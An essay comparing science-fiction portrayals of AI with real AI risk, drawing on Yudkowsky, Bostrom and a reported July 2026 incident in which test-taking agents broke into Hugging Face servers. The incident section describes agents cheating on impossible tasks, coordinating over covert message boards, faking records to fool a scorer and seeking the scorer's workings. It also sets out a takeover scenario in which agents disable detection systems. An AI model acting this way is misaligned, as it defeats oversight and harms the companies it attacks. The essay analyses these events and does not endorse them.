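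Filtering also has a drawback, because a model that has never read about deception may be worse at recognizing it. If it found a way to cheat during later training, it might not realize that people consider this wrong. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, examples of AIs behaving well worked much better than filtering, and many of those examples had to mention bad behavior because they showed an AI considering the bad option before rejecting it.

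Adding good examples also seems to reduce general ability by a fairly small amount, with Tice and colleagues measuring an average loss of two to four percentage points on tests. The *AI 2027* team has suggested giving an AI a million stories about AIs that cooperate with people, and Transformer mentions a $5,000 grant to explore an "AI fiction publishing house". OpenAI's results give reason to doubt that a large number of stories will help much on its own, and Anthropic's suggest that the stories should explain why the AI behaves well.

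Good examples might also hide a problem without removing it. Qureshi, summarizing an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, describes a model trained on a mixture of harmful seafood recipes and normal ones. It generally behaved well but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea. A model trained on stories about many kind AIs and a few murderous ones might behave well until a prompt resembled a thriller. Evans was studying bad training examples rather than stories, but companies that add positive fiction to their training data should test for this.

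Writers can keep warning people about AI, because a company can leave *2001* out of its training text and the public can still watch it. But many people now ask chatbots about AI risk, and a model trained on text without the arguments would give them poor answers. If labelling works for stories about AI, it would let a model explain what HAL did and why it was wrong.

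## Which features of stories mislead and which clarify

Novels and films have no labels showing which parts to take seriously. Someone who has watched HAL kill his crew might learn to give machines clearer orders, or only to distrust calm voices. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people who want to understand AI should not start from stories at all.

### Generalizing from fictional evidence

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky says that when he brings up advanced AI, people usually first ask whether he means something like *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He expects them to defend the comparison by saying that nobody claims the films are true, but that their writers have already thought somewhat about the future, so there is no reason to start again from nothing.

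One of his answers is that a forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes, while a storyteller has to choose one. He illustrates this with a parody in which a hero boarding an alien spacecraft carries a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. Nobody could follow a whole novel written this way, so an author who has no idea what a machine would do still has to show it doing something.

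A film's title also makes a long list of claims look like one. Yudkowsky calls the idea that AIs will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, a 100-bit proposition, meaning roughly that it is one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely possibilities. It would take 98 bits of evidence to narrow these down to four, and only two more to pick out the right one. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped the first 98 bits of evidence. The figure of 100 is only an illustration, but most of the evidence is needed to find a possibility that deserves attention.

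The film people think of also affects what they ask next. Anyone thinking of *The Matrix* will picture robot armies and wonder who will win. They are less likely to wonder how many kinds of mind people could build, or how much depends on the choices people make at the start. Journalists ask Yudkowsky whether the future will be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, and he compares this to asking whether to cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich, where either answer accepts that there are only two options.

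A film can mislead viewers who know it is fiction. Viewers of *The Terminator* didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the day Skynet attacks. But when Yudkowsky suggests that people might build a very smart AI, they ask whether that led to nuclear war in the film. They treat the film as a historical case because it is easy to remember. Similarly, people who have seen the Borg, the part-machine villains of *Star Trek*, expect anyone with a computer linked to their brain to be cold and walk heavily. Yudkowsky would rather they asked how anyone knows that computer-assisted telepathy makes people less nice.

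Yudkowsky once treated fiction as evidence himself. During a discussion of superintelligence, someone said Vernor Vinge didn't seem to think that linking brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, isn't especially powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled, then realized he was defending the abilities of someone who didn't exist. He could fairly have said that Vinge chose to depict Tunç as crippled, perhaps for reasons unrelated to what Vinge expected to happen. That choice is a fact about a real person, so it can be evidence of what Vinge thought, but only weak evidence.

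Research on audiences supports part of this argument. Most of the Budapest students who pictured the Terminator didn't expect to meet one, so the film came to mind without their believing it. The evidence is weaker for Yudkowsky's suggestion that a two-hour film could do great damage to people's judgement. He bases it partly on experiments in which a glimpse of a single word influenced people's estimates, and psychologists have since had trouble replicating some well-known experiments on such effects. Young and Carpenter also found no significant overall effect from reminding people of films. But Yudkowsky worries most that remembered stories stop people from imagining anything for themselves, and an opinion survey wouldn't detect that.

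### Good-story bias and the cost of detail

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a related problem he called good-story bias. If people's sense of what is realistic comes partly from films and novels, they will overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good stories. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and nothing to replace it. This may be much more likely than human heroes defeating an army of robots, but it would be less entertaining. Bostrom suggested giving more credence to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones. He thought this might raise the total probability people assign to the worst disasters.

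Correcting for a bias toward futures that make good stories might also lower estimates of AI risk. A future in which AI companies fix their worst mistakes in time through routine work would make a dull film, so by Bostrom's reasoning we should also consider it more likely than it seems. He presented the bias as a supposition and called the research on how people misjudge risks ambiguous, so nobody knows how large a correction to make.

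Details make a plot less likely even if its subject is realistic. Suppose that a film needs five things to be true: a lone inventor builds the AI, it wakes up suddenly, it hates people, it fights with humanoid robots, and people win the war. If each has a 50% chance and they are independent, the chance of all five is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03125,

or about 3%. A viewer who finds each step believable may still feel that the whole story is about as likely as any one of them.

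The details of a plot often depend on each other. If the first of five details has a 50% chance of happening and each later one has an 80% chance given those before it, the whole plot has about a 20% chance. But a plot can never be more likely than its least likely detail.

The 3% is the chance that all five details occur, not the chance of an AI disaster. If a disaster needed only two particular details of the five, the chance of both occurring would be 25%, and there may be other ways for a disaster to happen that the film leaves out. Showing that a film's plot is very unlikely therefore does little to show that AI is safe.

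### The case for using stories

The cryptographer Matthew Green complained that people in AI safety seemed either to be worried about biased content or to have seen *Terminator* too many times. Daniel Drezner defended fictional comparisons in reply, saying that with so few real precedents, it is surprising how seldom people mention the film. The best real comparison he had seen was with "gain-of-function" research, in which biologists give viruses new abilities to study them.

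This explains why people turn to films, but it doesn't make the films reliable. A better defence is that fiction can suggest hypotheses. By Yudkowsky's own account, the hardest step is finding a possibility worth considering, and a novelist may think of one that specialists have missed. Readers then have to look elsewhere for evidence of how likely it is. In Kaplan's account, Reagan took a question raised by *WarGames* to a general, who answered it.

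A thought experiment can be useful without an estimate of how likely its scenario is. "Runaround" shows how two sensible rules can leave a robot stuck between them, which is worth knowing even if nobody ever sends a robot to Mercury.

Considering only what has already happened is also risky. In a paper on cognitive biases, Yudkowsky (2008) observed that people tend to treat the small hazards they have experienced as a limit on how bad things can get. They may underrate the risk of extinction because humanity has never been through it. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a writer on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money argued that understanding the danger requires imagining things that sound like science fiction.

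A reader can learn from a story without committing what Yudkowsky calls the fallacy of generalizing from fictional evidence by restating the plot without its characters. For example, "Skynet attacked when people tried to switch it off" becomes "a system with a goal may resist anything that would stop it from reaching that goal". Researchers can look for evidence for or against the second statement.

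### Features that tend to mislead

Stories include some features because the audience needs a villain or the producers need an ending. These features are more likely to mislead people than those that would still make sense if the machine had no human feelings.

Hatred is an easy motive for an audience to understand, but people who expect it will look for hostility and may relax when a system is polite. Bostrom's 2002 paper includes a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into a calculating device. This kills the person who asked, though the system is not hostile to them.

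In *Hollywood Totally Lied to Us About AI*, the novelist and film critic John Scalzi traces cinema's human-like machines to older monsters. He sees the Terminator as a golem and the machines of *The Matrix* as relatives of vampires, and he thinks film-makers borrowed from legend because they had no other model of a non-human mind. A humanoid body misleads because it puts the danger in one place, where people can lock it out or shoot it. A program can run as a thousand copies at once, and it may find a stolen password more useful than a pair of hands.

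Victor Frankenstein works alone, and the robot in *Ex Machina* is largely the work of one reclusive executive. A single inventor gives the plot someone to blame and to stop. Real AI companies employ large teams, build on published research and have competitors close behind, so stopping one person would probably change little. Stories about a lone genius also draw attention away from dull decisions, such as which servers a model can reach during a test.

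In Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), a computer becomes conscious after its owners add enough hardware. Stories about a sudden awakening lead readers to confuse whether a machine is conscious with what it can do. A machine with no inner life could still be dangerous, and people waiting for it to wake up might ignore the warning signs. AI could also improve very quickly without any such awakening.

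A war that humans can win gives a film its last act, but portraying AI risk this way can also encourage people to wait for an attack that they might not survive.

### Features that tend to clarify

HAL's orders conflict, and so do the laws that keep Speedy circling the pool. A real machine can also be given conflicting instructions, without having any feelings about them, and engineers can search for these conflicts in advance. Real conflicts will often be messier than fictional ones, which authors design for readers to work out.

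An agent with almost any goal has reason to hide what it is doing if its overseers would stop it once they knew. The Moties hide their Warriors, and the humans in *That Alien Message* hide their intelligence, so readers of these stories have a reason to be wary when such an agent behaves well.

William Hertling's novel *Avogadro Corp* (2011) begins with a program that suggests how to word an email to get the reply you want. In *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, James Yu (2026) describes how the program gathers computing resources and influence as it tries to protect its own future. The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" and Agent-5 in *AI 2027* take control by being helpful. The machine in such stories doesn't need to win a fight, because people give it more access each time it makes their lives easier. This may be the most valuable clarifying feature, because films about killer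 robots leave it out and companies have good commercial reasons to give AI systems more access.

Stories in which people disagree are more realistic than stories in which humanity unites as soon as the enemy appears. In *The Mote in God's Eye*, Horvath, Kutuzov and Bury have different goals in dealing with the Moties, and the committee in *AI 2027* splits 6–4 over a system it already suspects. The real people who make decisions about AI also have different rivals, interests and information. But readers who come to see division as inevitable may give up on agreements that were possible.

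### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

The break-in of July 2026 is a good test of these features because investigators could read much of what the agents wrote while carrying it out. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI analysing about 1,300 transcripts, and they describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

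The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data proving it had succeeded. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the targets. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them started the main message board by creating folders on OpenAI's package server and using the folder names as messages.

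According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the agents found a way to work out the flag for any task within four hours. They could have submitted it and passed, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and thought the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had not set up. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, in *'Warning shots' for AI*, reports that the agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and took full control of one.

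Wijk and colleagues counted more than 70,000 messages and files from the 1,200 or so agents on the message board. They selected 100 of the roughly 700 attackers from those that joined during the busiest hour, and had an AI model classify their motives. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents or the group. An agent could have several motives. The investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail.

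| Feature | Match? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hatred | No | The agents wanted to pass a test |
| Humanoid body | No | They were programs running on servers |
| One inventor | No | A company launched tens of thousands of agents |
| Sudden awakening | No | Agents had used unauthorized message boards since May |
| Winnable war | Unclear | Hugging Face shut the agents out, but many had already stopped |
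| Conflicting instructions | Partly | The permitted method could not solve many of the tasks |
| Concealment | Partly | Agents faked records to fool a scorer, but seldom tried to fool people |
| Useful service that spreads control | No | The agents were taking a test and had no customers |
| Divided human factions | Unknown | The investigation was about the agents |

The misleading features matched the break-in poorly, as expected, but the clarifying ones matched it only in part. All nine features were also chosen after the break-in, so they may fit it better than they would fit the next incident.

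In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent found working login details for the site, and others organized most of what followed. A film-maker reading the transcripts could still cast a different agent as the mastermind, because it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. But that agent was not a main coordinator of the attack.

OpenAI had some warning before 8 July. Agents had gained administrator access to the package server on 26 June, and their activity overloaded it on 4 July. Participation in the attack still rose suddenly. After one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, the share of message-board agents taking part rose within hours from about 20% to over 90%. The agents had not awakened as machines do in science fiction, and a successful technique can spread quickly through a group of agents without any of them becoming self-aware.

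The agents' situation matches HAL's conflicting orders less closely than it seems to, because their instructions clearly ruled out other methods and many agents recognized that they were breaking them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." HAL's makers needed to remove a contradiction from his orders, whereas OpenAI would do better to remove the broken tasks or give agents credit for reporting that a task can't be done.

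The agents came closest to the Moties in concealing what they did. They learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked results. All the fakes found were small tests, but the investigators could have missed subtler ones. The agents said they wanted to fool the automated scorer. They seldom tried to deceive people, although one described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as "diagnostics". Unlike the Moties, they made little effort to hide what they were thinking, which is how the investigators learned their motives.

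The agents of 2026 may have read about tricks like theirs, but they developed and improved their own version over several days. That counts against what Scalzi wrote about real AI shortly after Google's AI recommended putting glue on pizza. He thought a chatbot would never hide in a closet to deceive stormtroopers, as C-3PO does in *Star Wars*, unless the trick was in its data.

Some of the agents also agreed to risk failing their own tasks, or to end their runs early, so that others could learn from the result. Few films about AI would lead people to expect this; HAL and Skynet, for example, fight to stay switched on. One agent that still had a large budget concluded, "Sacrifice rational." It had already seen its flag by cheating and thought it would probably fail anyway. Staying on is only an instrumental goal, so an agent may give it up when something else serves its purposes better. People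 who watched only for self-preservation would have missed these sacrifices. They would also have been wrong to count on agents to report each other. At least one agent refused to join the attack, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a human.

The investigation is a better example of a useful service than the attack. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though copies of that model made up about 5% of the attackers. The investigators caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, but they could not have done the work in the time available without it. They kept control of the investigation, but for the same reason people could come to depend on a system they don't fully trust.

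It is also hard to say that people won a war. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators don't know, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed its frontier development and helped rally the industry behind an open letter, which suggests some cooperation between human factions in the first weeks.

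Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had at first wrongly assumed that a few agents had broken out separately and wanted to steal the answers. She now thinks a later group could do much worse. In her account, agents might keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, disable the systems that could detect it, and recruit newer models, while governments came to depend on those models. She expects agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, and says the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating of early 2026 to a full takeover.

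Her account is also a story, and each added step makes the whole less likely, although success at the first step would make the others easier. "More than halfway" is a personal impression, since nobody has a way to measure the distance to a takeover. But she starts from behaviour that she and her colleagues observed, and other researchers can check whether agents become able to take the first step.

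### Scoring old stories

After almost any event, someone can find a story that seems to have predicted it. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten said, not entirely as a joke, that *Colossus: The Forbin Project* looked more and more like a documentary. In that 1970 film, American and Soviet defence computers communicate with each other and take control of the world. The July agents also communicated in ways their makers had not intended, but they did so to get a passing score rather than to take control.

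Yu ranked old stories more systematically. He divided the real development of AI into 15 features, such as learning from human feedback and uneven ability, and gave each story up to five points for each feature. Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) came first, with an overall score of 65. Its characters spend years teaching and correcting software pets, then struggle to keep them running after the company that sold them collapses. Yu also admires a scene in Heinlein's novel in which the computer learns what is funny from two people's ratings of jokes, and tends to side with one of them when they disagree.

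These scores are one person's judgements, and Yu chose the features after seeing how AI had turned out. The ranking also depends on how he combines the scores. A 2020 story by Ken Liu comes second, but by simple addition it gets 45 points out of 75, behind Heinlein's novel and Kim Stanley Robinson's *Aurora*, which both get 46. Liu also had the advantage of writing when researchers already had large language models.

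The ranking is even less useful for judging which stories give good warnings, because none of the 15 features is about danger. A story about harmless AIs, such as Chiang's pets, could rank first. To test the warnings, several people would have to write down what each story implies a dangerous AI would do, then independently score those predictions against later incidents.
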